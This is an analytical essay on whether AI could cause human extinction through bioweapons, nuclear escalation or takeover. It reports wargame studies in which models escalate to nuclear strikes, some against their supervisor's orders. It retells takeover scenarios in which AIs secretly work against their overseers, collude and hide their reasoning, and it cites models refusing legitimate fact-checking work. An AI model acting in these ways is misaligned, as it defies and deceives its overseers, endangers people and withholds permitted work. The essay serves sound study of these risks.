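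There is a reasonable case that AI will make deliberate pandemics more likely, but a much weaker case that any of them would cause human extinction. Extinction can't be ruled out, especially if AI changes what experts can make. The uplift trials provide almost no evidence about this risk, and it is a mistake to cite them as if they did.

### Safeguards

In August 2026 RAND published a plan of nine safeguards against AI-assisted biological attack, with Steph Guerra as lead author. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) explains that the plan covers only attacks about ten times the scale of COVID-19 or worse, and concentrates on preventing a release. If scale means deaths, and COVID-19's toll is taken to be the World Health Organization's estimate of about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, the threshold is around 150 million deaths. More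 than 98 per cent of humanity would survive an event of that size, so the plan is mostly meant to prevent catastrophes well short of extinction.

The nine measures have four aims:

- **Information:** keep the most dangerous knowledge, data and AI abilities from people likely to misuse them.
- **Materials:** make it harder to get what an attacker would physically need.
- **Detection:** find signs of misuse early, partly by having AI companies, suppliers and government agencies pool warnings that mean little separately.
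- **Deterrence:** persuade potential attackers that an attack would fail or would cost them too much.

The RAND team wants all four because attackers differ, and it sorts attackers into six types, from an individual with few resources to a state whose science is close to America's. Controls on information and materials may stop the individual. A state can usually get around them, but it has more to lose and is easier to deter. Public health serves as deterrence here as well as treatment, since attackers have less reason to start an outbreak that the target can quickly contain.

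Deterrence would be least effective against anyone who wanted extinction. A government that hopes to survive has a reason not to release a pathogen that would kill its own people, but an apocalyptic group does not. ScholarPeer notes that ideologically driven groups are hard to deter but fairly easy to disrupt. A misaligned AI might also be hard to deter, and training it to refuse dangerous requests from users would not help if it came up with the attack itself. Controls on materials and a strong public health response would still help, because they work whatever the attacker's motives.

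Restrictions on information hinder legitimate science. Guerra told Axios that biological data is open because people collect it to make discoveries and save lives, and proposed tiers of access so that approved scientists could still use the datasets most prone to misuse. Filters on AI models already block some harmless work. In *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026), the biosecurity researcher Stephen Turner describes using AI agents to check the facts in a review of the field. Nearly every model refused at some point, and Turner gave up and checked it by hand. Yet 89.6 per cent of the novices in Zhang's study reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information from models despite the safeguards.

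In *Deterrence by Resilience*, a study for Harvard's Belfer Center, Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) count the need for laboratories, trained staff, specialised equipment and experimental testing among the important physical barriers that attackers still face. They have less confidence in the rules for AI. Companies write their own safety frameworks, which follow no common standard and may weaken under competition, and they cannot control models that anyone can download. The study recommends that the US government make safety testing and incident reporting compulsory for high-risk systems.

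The RAND team expects the hardest of its nine measures to take more than four years to build, and several would be weaker if the United States acted alone. Guerra told Axios that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed" in biological AI. If that is right, there is still time to put the easier measures in place, but four years is a long time at the current pace of AI progress. The models used in the only large laboratory trial were out of date within about a year.

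## AI in nuclear crises

RAND researchers studying extinction risk expected some people to survive even an all-out nuclear war. Such a war could still kill billions, and AI might make it more likely without controlling any weapons.

### How AI could make nuclear war more likely

One worry is that AI could leave leaders less time to make decisions in a nuclear crisis. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) estimates that leaders have traditionally had roughly 15 to 30 minutes to verify an apparent attack and choose a response. New missiles that use AI to manoeuvre could cut this to less than ten. People in a hurry tend to settle on the first idea they hear. In the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, many of the most dangerous American proposals came up in the first few days, and leaders had time to drop them.

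AI could also give leaders a false picture of events. According to the same commentary, fabricated images and videos have already misled heads of state, including leaders of nuclear powers. AI can also mislead leaders without anyone intending it. The Global Challenges Foundation (2025) warns that military AI can make distorted predictions if its training data over-represents certain regions or kinds of conflict, and there is no data from a nuclear war between nuclear powers. Rivals may also misjudge each other's AI, which is much harder to count than ships or warheads.

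Finally, AI might give leaders advice that favours escalation. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) quotes Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, as saying that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos" but that chatbots already advise human strategists. Even if a president makes the final decision, a model may have drawn up the options. Researchers have studied this possibility the most, because they can put a language model in an imaginary crisis and see what it chooses.

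### The first simulations

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) simulated eight invented nations, loosely based on real ones, with the same model making decisions for all eight. Each simulation lasted 14 turns, each representing a day. On each turn, a nation could send messages and take up to three other actions, ranging from trade talks to a full nuclear attack. The team tested five models in three scenarios: an invasion, a cyberattack and a start with no crisis. They ran each combination ten times, for 150 simulations in all, and did not tell the models that the world was simulated.

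All five models escalated at the start, even when there was no crisis, and none showed a statistically significant move towards peace afterwards. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. Nuclear strikes made up between 0.1 and 0.2 per cent of the actions of GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat. GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the usual training in safety and following instructions, launched them in about 7 per cent of its actions and once justified an attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it."

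In the neutral situation, nuclear strikes made up 0.2 per cent of GPT-3.5's actions. Its eight nations took nearly 600 actions per two-week simulation, so this rate produced an average of 1.2 strikes per simulation. Later studies report shares of games or answers instead of actions, so their percentages can't be compared directly with this one.

The models in this study are now very old, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes similar results from 12 newer models, published by Xu and colleagues in 2025. Some of these models launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders, and better reasoning did not reduce the problem.

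### Payne's 21 games

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear superpowers, loosely inspired by the Cold War. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, declared an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the declaration. They chose at the same time, from 30 options ranging from complete surrender to full-scale nuclear war. The side that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. Nuclear-level actions had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of turning into something more extreme, and only the side responsible knew that this was an accident.

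At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games, or 95 per cent. In 16 games, at least one side threatened a strategic strike, an attack on the other's homeland. In the only game without nuclear use, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) reports the same percentage for games in which both sides made nuclear threats and displays.

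| Model | Games in which it used tactical weapons | Games in which it reached strategic threats | Games in which it reached full-scale nuclear war |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Threats seldom worked. After one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time, and only 18 per cent of the time if the action was tactical nuclear use or worse. A losing model might become less violent, but no model ever chose any of the eight options for conceding, which ranged from a minimal concession to complete surrender. The mildest action any model chose was returning to its starting position, which made up about 7 per cent of choices.

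GPT-5.2's behavior varied the most between games. In the nine games without a deadline, it rarely used nuclear weapons and lost every game against another model. In the 12 games with a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons every time and won three quarters of its games against other models. Payne concludes that a model can look safe in one setting and be dangerous in another. But only certain scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change.

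Full-scale nuclear war occurred three times, and only Gemini chose it deliberately. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser action, and the accident rule turned it into all-out war. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique of the study, disputes how Payne designed and interpreted this rule. Its title matches the count of two accidental wars and one deliberate war, but three cases are too few to support a comparison between accidents and decisions. Bad luck was also only partly responsible for the accidental wars, since GPT-5.2 had already chosen a nuclear campaign in one game and a final nuclear warning in the other.

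### How much of this comes from the game?

Payne's rules gave territory to whichever side escalated further, and counted full-scale war as mutual destruction only if both sides chose it on the same turn. A model that played to win therefore had a good reason to escalate, but in reality a leader who "won" a nuclear exchange might still have lost several cities.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect that such rules explain much of the result. The two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute. The players set their own goals and could make any move. They avoided war, even when one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson then told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players began using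 nuclear weapons.

This is the closest thing to an attempt to replicate Payne's result, and it did not produce the same behaviour until the goal changed. But League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their game differed from Payne's in its goals and in having no menu of moves. They say they can't tell which difference mattered. A few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, varying one feature at a time, could show which did.

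In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) tested nine models under extreme incentives to launch. Each model advised a country that could destroy a defenceless opponent, win at once and face no retaliation. Touchent told the models that the leadership expected to win, and did not mention civilians. GPT-5.2 recommended a launch at least 93 per cent of the time in every version of the test, even when its country was already certain to win.

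Other models were less consistent. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs in English and none in Japanese. In a separate test with English instructions, telling it to reason in Japanese instead of English cut its launch rate from 93 to 37 per cent. In Japanese, the model often brought up the moral consequences of an attack, which the prompt had not mentioned. A model is not a reliable adviser on nuclear war if its decisions depend on the language it reasons in, even if switching languages happens to make it launch less often.

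The largest study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), found much less nuclear use. The researchers collected about 380,000 answers from eight models to questions on nuclear policy. Roughly half of the 151 underlying scenarios concerned a crisis and offered five options: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, and using nuclear force. Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of answers, but chose nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent, depending on the model.

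All three of these 2026 studies tested GPT-5.2. It almost never used nuclear weapons in one, used them in 64 per cent of its games in another, and nearly always launched them in the third. The measures differ, since a model has many chances to use a weapon in a game but only one when asked a single question. Even so, a fixed tendency to use nuclear weapons can't explain results this far apart. The situation and the rules clearly matter a great deal, as League and Dawson suspect, though models also differ from one another in identical situations.

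The answers were also unstable. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, shuffling the order of the options, and a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43 per cent of the crisis prompts. For 24 per cent, it sometimes chose a nuclear option and sometimes a non-nuclear one. On average, models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea, compared with 10 per cent when advising the United States. Real differences in policy may explain some of that gap, but they can't explain why a model's answers changed when the same question was repeated.

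### From a simulation to a government

None of these studies involved a human leader. A model's choice would lead to a real nuclear strike only if a government used such a model in a crisis, the model recommended a strike, and the leader followed the recommendation. The simulations provide evidence about only the second of these conditions. Real leaders can also consult allies and call rivals, and their own families could be killed in a nuclear war.

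It is also unclear whether the models are more aggressive than people would be. Rivera and colleagues note that people in similar wargames tend to be more cautious, but Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models' answers. Payne suggests that the taboo against nuclear use may have held since 1945 only because no crisis has been severe enough to break it. A model's choices in a game may also differ from its assessments of real events. When asked about an actual conflict involving Iran in March 2026, the models in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) rated a nuclear detonation as highly unlikely and nuclear threats as much more plausible.

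AI Frontiers argues that political leaders would never hand over the most important decision of their lives or blindly follow a machine's advice against their own judgement, and that authoritarian leaders would be even less willing to do so. The argument is persuasive about handing over the decision but less so about advice, because a leader who is unsure what to do has no firm judgement for the machine to contradict. Rivera and colleagues worry that people under pressure could come to approve a system's proposals with little thought, which would leave the system in charge in practice.

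### Promises of human control

The United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan had all said in some form by August 2026 that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues. The other two nuclear-armed states, Israel and North Korea, had not. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on the principle in late 2024, and an American defence law for the 2025 fiscal year also calls for keeping a human in the loop.

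These promises are worth having, but they mostly cover the decision itself. A government could keep its word while its leader relied on AI to assess whether an attack was under way and recommend a response. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France went further, promising human control over actions critical to *informing* a decision as well as carrying it out. How that works in practice is unclear. Futurism quotes Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists, who told Politico in 2025 that the Pentagon had no standing guidance on the matter, "as far as we can tell". A senior official said the administration supported human control.

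Checking such promises would be difficult. Inspectors can count missiles and measure the radiation from a warhead, but Fujimoto and Benz point out that nobody has an equivalent test for what an AI system will do. Older forms of arms control are also weakening. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026.

### Will AI cause the next big war?

Zachary Burdette and three colleagues at RAND think it probably won't. In a 2025 article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, they considered six ways in which AI might lead to war:

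- A country gains an advantage from AI and sees a chance to attack.
- A country attacks early because it fears that a rival will gain such an advantage.
- AI makes war cheaper in lives and money, so leaders are more willing to fight.
- AI causes economic and social upheaval, and leaders start a war to distract from it.
- A military AI system does something nobody intended.
- AI gives leaders wrong or overly hawkish advice.

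They found all six unlikely to trigger a major war directly. Leaders usually try to manage crises, nuclear weapons discourage attacks, and institutions and human oversight catch many mistakes. This is a useful corrective to the simulations, which leave out most of these restraints. But the restraints could weaken. Human oversight is less effective if people have only a few minutes to decide, or if they get all their information from the system they oversee.

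AI could also make nuclear war more likely and still probably not cause one. Rethink Priorities' *Examining pathways through which narrow AI systems might increase the likelihood of nuclear war*, which its author calls a sketch, includes a guess that AI has raised the chance of nuclear war over the next 30 years by around 30 per cent in relative terms. If the chance would have been 10 per cent without AI, it would now be 13 per cent. Nuclear war would still be unlikely, and if one occurred, the odds would be better than three to one that it would have happened without AI. On those numbers RAND's conclusion would be correct, but three extra percentage points of risk would still be a very serious harm.

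### Could a nuclear war cause extinction?

Most of the deaths in a large nuclear war might come from hunger. Burning cities would send soot high into the atmosphere, where it could block sunlight for years and ruin harvests around the world, an effect known as nuclear winter. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated the consequences in *Nature Food* in 2022, using models of the climate, crops and fisheries. Three of their scenarios show the range:

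| War | Soot (million tonnes) | Direct deaths | Deaths from famine by the end of the second year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| India and Pakistan, smallest | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, largest | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States and Russia | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

In the worst case, calories from crops fell by about 90 per cent within three to four years. The famine estimates assume that international trade stops and that food is distributed to keep as many people alive as possible. Roughly a billion people would still survive the first two years, more than a thousand times the number of survivors in Vermeer's calculation for a disease that kills 99.99 per cent of humanity.

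The true toll could be much lower than Xia's figures. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory modelled the fires from a war between India and Pakistan and found that far less soot would reach the upper atmosphere than earlier studies had assumed. Alan Robock and other nuclear winter researchers replied that the Los Alamos team had simulated an area with too little to burn. The toll could also be higher, since Xia's figures leave out deaths from disease, radiation and the breakdown of public order.

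Survivors would be unevenly spread, which would make extinction less likely but would not help most people. Food production would fall least in parts of the Southern Hemisphere. In 2022, Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson, who study island refuges, identified Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu as likely to keep feeding their people through a severe loss of sunlight. These countries would have trouble replacing imported fuel and machinery, and might have to cope with large numbers of refugees. But humans would go extinct only if all these populations died out, along with everyone else.

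In 2012, Luke Oman, a climate scientist who co-wrote a leading study of nuclear winter, estimated the chance that the 150-million-tonne scenario would leave nobody alive at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. This is one person's judgement about something no one has seen, and the chance that the models have missed something important may well be larger than the estimate.

If AI raised the chance of a war on that scale by three percentage points, it would add 3 in a million to the chance of human extinction, using the higher of Oman's figures, or 3 in 10,000 if Oman was a hundred times too optimistic. It would also add about 170 million deaths on average, using Xia's figures for a war between the United States and Russia. The case for keeping AI from making nuclear war more likely is therefore very strong, but it rests almost entirely on the billions of people who would die in such a war,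 rather than on the risk of extinction.

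## Who survives if AI takes power suddenly

The Existential Risk Observatory argued in its reply to RAND that an AI could take control of the world first and cause extinction later, if that were its goal. Extinction would then depend on what AI systems do once they hold effectively all power. Two long scenarios published in 2025 describe takeovers of this kind, and a few researchers have tried to estimate how many people would survive one.

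### Two scenarios

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and the president of MIRI, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that if anyone builds superhuman AI, everyone will die. According to Hiscott's *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they regard losing control of such an AI as the default result. Part of the book is a story about Sable, an AI that escapes the control of Galvanic, a fairly careful company, and eventually kills everyone. Scott Alexander notes in his Astral Codex Ten review that the story comes with warnings that it is only an example.

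Alexander also helped write the other scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a prediction of how superhuman AI might arrive. It draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Kokotajlo and colleagues thought 2027 was the most likely year for AI to match people in all areas, though their median dates ranged from 2028 to 2035.

In the scenario *AI 2027*, staff at a fictional American company called OpenBrain have found signs by October 2027 that its best model, Agent-4, is secretly working against them. A committee of executives and officials must decide whether to keep using it. In the *race* ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue, and everyone is dead by the end of 2030. In the *slowdown* ending, it votes 6–4 to slow down, OpenBrain soon shuts Agent-4 off, and people survive. In either ending, two members changing their votes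 would have reversed the decision.

How the AI kills people matters less to these outcomes than the assumptions about the world in which it takes power:

| | Sable's story | *AI 2027*, race | *AI 2027*, slowdown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speed | Slow, by the authors' standards | About two and a half years from the last chance of control to extinction | Superintelligence by April 2028, after a step back to safer models |
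| Most powerful AIs | One, misaligned | Two, both misaligned, which merge | Two, one of them loyal to its American overseers |
| AI's need for human workers | Temporary | Ends as robots multiply | Also ends |
| Result | Extinction | Extinction | People survive, but it is unclear who rules |

### Speed

Yudkowsky and Soares made their story slow on purpose. They explain in *Why did you have Sable’s expansion phase go that way?*, on the book's website, that Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible. They find it entirely plausible that Sable would then have reached superintelligence easily, and the story could have skipped most of its middle. People would have had no warning and nothing to learn from.

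If AI advanced more slowly, there might be several years when AI systems were about as good as human researchers but could not yet overpower anyone. People could study those systems and use them for safety research. One critic of MIRI's argument guessed that three such years would make a takeover about a third as likely. Yudkowsky replies that the hardest step would remain, because whatever people learn from weak systems, their methods must work the first time on a system strong enough to take over. He is right that this step exists, but that doesn't mean the methods would probably fail there. Their success depends on how the stronger system differs from the weaker ones and whether those differences affect the methods.

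In the race ending of *AI 2027*, people lose their last realistic chance of control in December 2027 but live until the middle of 2030. During that time, most diseases become curable, poverty ends, and people trust the AI more with every week that passes without a betrayal. Surviving the first years after a takeover would therefore be poor evidence that people were safe.

Kokotajlo and colleagues explain in a note that the AI waits because it cares much more about reliability than speed. If it started settling space a few years late, it would lose only a tiny fraction of the resources it could ever reach, but it might lose everything in a failed coup.

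If the AI loses almost nothing from a delay of a few years, it also loses almost nothing by leaving some room for people, which makes the story's ending harder to explain. The AI expands around human settlements for about three months and then kills everyone because they are in the way. That makes sense only if it cares less about people than about a very small loss. In another note, Kokotajlo and colleagues call it "quite plausible" that Agent-4 would care about people to some extent.

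They don't recommend either ending. In 2026 they published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which, according to Rodriguez and Cox, describes what they think should happen instead. In it, the United States and China make a verifiable deal to prevent runaway acceleration of AI research, and superintelligence arrives in 2040, after about a decade of cautious safety work. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group also wants AI companies to be open about everything except their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

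### Rival AIs

In the race ending, having several powerful AIs doesn't make humans safer, even though the AIs could watch one another. DeepCent-2, the leading Chinese model, works out what its American rival is doing, because it would do the same given the chance, but it doesn't warn anyone. The two AIs agree to support each other against the humans, and in 2029 they design a shared successor that inherits both sets of goals and has no rival.

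In the slowdown ending, DeepCent-2 is just as misaligned and considers the Chinese population an annoying impediment. But the American model, Safer-4, is stronger and wants its overseers' side to flourish. In a secret bargain between the two, Safer-4 gets most of the resources in space and can do more or less what it likes on Earth. DeepCent-2, which doesn't care what happens to Earth, gets the remaining resources in space. People survive, even though one of the world's two most powerful AIs would have traded them away.

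The AIs strike a deal in both endings of AI 2027, but people survive only in the slowdown ending, where one party to the deal wants them alive and is strong enough to insist on it. Both endings involve more than one AI, so the number of AIs can't explain the different outcomes. Kokotajlo and colleagues concede that the slowdown ending makes optimistic technical assumptions about how well OpenBrain could align its models.

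Rival AI systems that failed to reach a deal could be more dangerous than either. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thought conflict between AI systems was the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. Growing a few days faster is worth almost nothing to AI systems as a group, but it could win a war for one of them, and a system fighting for its existence might not spare land or energy for people. Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive lead. In that case people wouldn't be caught in a war between AI systems, but their survival would depend entirely on one AI's goals.

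People also survive in the slowdown ending, but who governs them is left open. The oversight committee controls the AIs and could either hand that control to elected institutions or keep it for good. Kokotajlo and colleagues call both outcomes plausible, so Rodriguez and Cox are a little too definite when they sum up the two endings as extinction or "an irreversible concentration of power". If the committee kept its power forever, nearly everyone would be left without influence, but some people would still be in charge.

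### Does AI still need people?

An AI that depends on human workers has a reason to keep some of them alive. RAND lists the ability to run without human maintainers as one of its four conditions for extinction. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a debate between Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluation organisation METR, and Lee about when AI might gain this ability. Cotra defines *self-sufficient AI* as AI systems with enough mines, factories, power plants and robots to keep growing their own population without any human labour. Such systems would carry on even if a plague suddenly killed everyone.

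Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. The journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks there is less than a 10 per cent chance of it within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

Lee's main evidence is that useful robots have spread slowly. Six years after he reported on delivery robots that seemed about to spread widely, their maker had grown a great deal, but the robots were still not everywhere. Today's humanoid robots are also clumsy with their hands, expensive to repair and quick to run out of power. Knowledge is another obstacle. If every worker in the semiconductor industry vanished but the machines and textbooks remained, Lee thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because so much of what the workers know is not written down.

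Cotra suspects that robots' brains hold them back more than their bodies do, and expects the brains to improve quickly. Companies short of chips have strong reasons to train AI on the work done in chip factories, and a generally capable AI could learn unfamiliar jobs by trial and error. It might also invent a replacement for human labour other than humanoid robots. Lee's examples are good evidence about how quickly companies run by people deploy robots, but weaker evidence about a world in which AI designs the robots and manages the factories.

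*AI 2027* describes a very fast version of that world. Its robot economy produces a million robots a month by the end of 2028, and could double in about a year even without trading with people. As a reference point for that growth rate, Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that a modern car factory produces more than its own weight in cars each year. But a car factory buys its steel, chips and electricity from other people, and it can't make another car factory. Kokotajlo and colleagues accept that the robot economy would need human mines at first, and they assume that superintelligent AI would find substitutes before this need slowed its growth.

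An AI that depended on human labour would have a reason to keep the species alive, but it could let most people die and still have the workers it needed. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of workers are needed to sustain today's AI systems. Fifty million people is about 0.6 per cent of humanity. The workers would need others to grow their food and treat their illnesses, but even 500 million people would be only 6 per cent.

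Dependence on human workers does not prevent an AI takeover either. Lee thinks AI could in theory make all of a society's high-level decisions, with people following its instructions through earpieces, a decade or more before robots could replace those people. He doubts that people would accept this, and believes such a society would need tens of millions of human workers. Cotra thinks the number could fall into the thousands. An AI could then manage with a small group of people who had joined it willingly or under threat.

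### How close current systems are

Bengio and colleagues judged that the AI systems of early 2026 could not cause a loss of control, though models have improved since. Existing models also lack some of Sable's abilities. Sable reasons in raw numbers, for example, while current models reason in ordinary language, according to *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by AI in Context, which turned the story into a video. AI in Context thinks this could plausibly change within a few years. That could make a plot harder to notice, because people can read reasoning in ordinary language. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain regains control partly by going back to a less capable model that thinks in English.

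AI's physical dependence on people looks much harder to overcome soon. If Cotra's guess that AI depends on tens of millions of workers is roughly right, an AI that took power today would have to keep a large human population alive or stop running. This would protect people only if the AI wanted to keep running and understood what it needed.

### Greenblatt's estimate

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research assumes that misaligned AI has seized effectively all power and asks what happens to people. He puts the chance of extinction at about 25 per cent and expects about half of humanity to die on average. He calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative, but he lays out his reasoning clearly enough for a reader to change one step and see how the estimates change.

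Greenblatt considers three causes of death:

- **The takeover itself.** Killing people might help an AI to win power or keep it, and failed attempts along the way could kill many too.
- **Industrial expansion.** AI systems might cover the planet with industry and ruin the conditions that people need to live.
- **Hostile or strange preferences.** An AI might want people dead, or might want to alter them so much that Greenblatt counts it as death.

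Industrial expansion would kill everyone if the AI had no reason to keep people alive. Greenblatt thinks that keeping them alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Such a delay would matter little, because most of the resources an AI could ever use are so far away that reaching them would take billions of years. A month is about one part in 120 billion of 10 billion years. Greenblatt estimates that the AI would give up well under a billionth of everything it would eventually have, so even a very slight preference for keeping people alive could be enough.

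The preference might come from the AI's training, or from trade, if the AI expected to meet aliens who would reward it for having spared people. Greenblatt also includes *acausal trade*, in which two parties that can never communicate cooperate because each can predict what the other would do. He puts the chance that the AI would have at least a small motivation to spare people, from whatever source, at about 85 per cent.

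Greenblatt gives about a 20 per cent chance that a small motivation to spare people would not be enough. An impatient AI might not accept even a month's delay. AI systems in an industrial race might each fear losing ground by sparing people. Or an AI might never act on the motivation, just as people and organisations seldom act on tiny priorities unrelated to their other work. The chance that a small motivation exists and is enough is therefore 0.85 × 0.80, or 68 per cent, which Greenblatt rounds to 70. He raises this estimate slightly because the motivation might be large, and again because some AI systems might not want to expand quickly. That leaves about a 25 per cent chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity, including a 15 per cent chance that it kills everyone.

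| Cause | Chance of extinction | Wider toll |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Industrial expansion | 15% | About 30% of people die on average |
| Hostile or strange preferences | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself | 5% | About 25% of people die on average |

The figures for the takeover itself apply if industrial expansion has not already caused extinction. Adding up the chances of extinction gives 24 per cent, and treating the causes as independent gives between 22 and 23. Greenblatt says about 25. In the other 75 per cent of cases, he expects about 35 per cent of people to die. The expected share of humanity killed is then:

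0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51

That is about 4.2 billion people today. This figure is an average over very different outcomes, and Greenblatt thinks the takeover alone could kill most people or almost nobody.

Greenblatt's definitions lower his estimate of the chance of extinction a little. He would count people as alive if an AI scanned their brains and ran them as software with their consent. Someone who thinks that a copy is not a survivor would put it higher. The same question comes up in *AI 2027*, where robots scan the victims' brains and store the copies, and Kokotajlo and colleagues remark in a note that "arguably" only a few people died.

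Survival could also be grim. An AI that cared only slightly about people might destroy the natural world and keep them in shelters. Preserving the Earth would take more resources than keeping its people alive, although Greenblatt thinks it would probably still take less than a billionth of what the AI had.

### Would an AI care at all?

Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* gives three reasons why an AI that is completely indifferent to people might kill them. The AI could use the energy in the Earth's living things as well as the far larger supply elsewhere in the universe, and it would have reason to do so if that energy were worth more than the effort of collecting it. It might also consume the sun's energy, which would freeze the Earth. People are also a threat to the AI, because a species that has built one superintelligence could build another.

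An indifferent AI would not keep people for their usefulness either. Horses became much rarer after cars replaced them, and Soares thinks the remaining horses are there because some people like them. In *Resources for Chapter 5*, another page on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem. Soares told the Clearer Thinking podcast that if AI systems don't care about people at all, "we tend to die as a side effect".

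Soares's own figures suggest that an AI would gain little by killing everyone for energy. He estimates, from memory, that burning the living things on a square metre of land would yield a one-time gain of about as much energy as ten days of sunlight falling on it.

Christiano made a broader version of this point in a reply to the essay. He guessed that a powerful AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing people, and that it could protect itself from human resistance with a similarly tiny share. A trillionth of humanity's yearly income is about $100. People spend far more than that on things they hardly care about, and Christiano saw no good reason to be confident that an AI would be different. He thought the chance that a takeover kills billions was closer to 50 per cent than to 99 per cent, but complained that the essay explained poorly why it should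 be near 50 per cent rather than 1 per cent.

Soares answered that the essay was only about an indifferent AI, and that the chance of indifference needs a separate argument. He believes that making an AI care about people even a tiny amount, once it is extremely capable and has thought its values through, is almost as hard as solving alignment as a whole. He also thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care about something *like* people, which might not help the people who exist. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, for example, the AI fills offices after the extinction with bioengineered creatures that resemble people and excitedly approve of everything it does.

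Soares and Greenblatt agree that an AI with no motive to keep people alive would kill them. They disagree about how likely such an AI is, and Greenblatt's estimate of the risk of extinction depends heavily on this. He puts the chance that the AI would care at least slightly about people at 85 per cent, but one reader of his notes put it at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. Using 15 per cent and keeping the rest of his reasoning raises the chance of extinction after a takeover from about 25 per cent to about 85 per cent.

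Nobody can measure this number directly, because there is no superintelligence to study. Christiano's comparison with human spending is suggestive, but people evolved among other people, whereas an AI's preferences would come from its training. Soares's claim that slight concern is almost as hard to instil as full alignment is also unproven. Training can leave a system with a jumble of unintended preferences, and some of them might be about people. Greenblatt's 85 per cent and any estimate close to zero both seem too confident.

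### Levin's more polarised estimate

The researcher John Clark Levin expects a takeover to leave either nearly everyone alive or nearly everyone dead. He thinks people would fight back long before industrial growth killed them by accident. Either they would beat the AI before it gained a decisive advantage, or it would exterminate them to end the threat. He also argues that hospitals, armies and power grids keep deaths low until they fail, and then deaths rise suddenly.

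Levin compares this with airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, about half of the fatal ones kill everybody on board, and few kill around half the passengers. But an airliner's passengers are all in the same crash, while people are scattered across the world. Disasters such as the colonial epidemics in the Americas have killed many people in large populations and left many others alive. Levin's argument works better for an AI that deliberately hunts survivors than for deaths during a struggle for power.

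Levin gives a 29 per cent chance that humanity goes extinct or that the AI keeps only a tiny remnant alive, as if in a zoo. He gives an 8 per cent chance that an AI kills between 1 and 99 per cent of people, and a 63 per cent chance that it kills fewer than 1 per cent. These figures include futures in which AI does not take over. If it does, he expects about 89 per cent of people to die, while Greenblatt expects 50 per cent.

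Levin doesn't show how he reached 89 per cent, but a simple calculation gives that figure. Suppose the 29 and 8 per cent together make up all takeovers, and half of humanity dies on average in the 8 per cent. The expected share of deaths is then (0.29 + 0.08 × 0.5) ÷ 0.37, or 89 per cent. This assumes that no takeover kills hardly anyone. If 10 of the remaining 63 percentage points were such takeovers, the figure would fall to about 70 per cent. Much of the gap between Levin and Greenblatt may therefore come from whether they count takeovers with few or no deaths.

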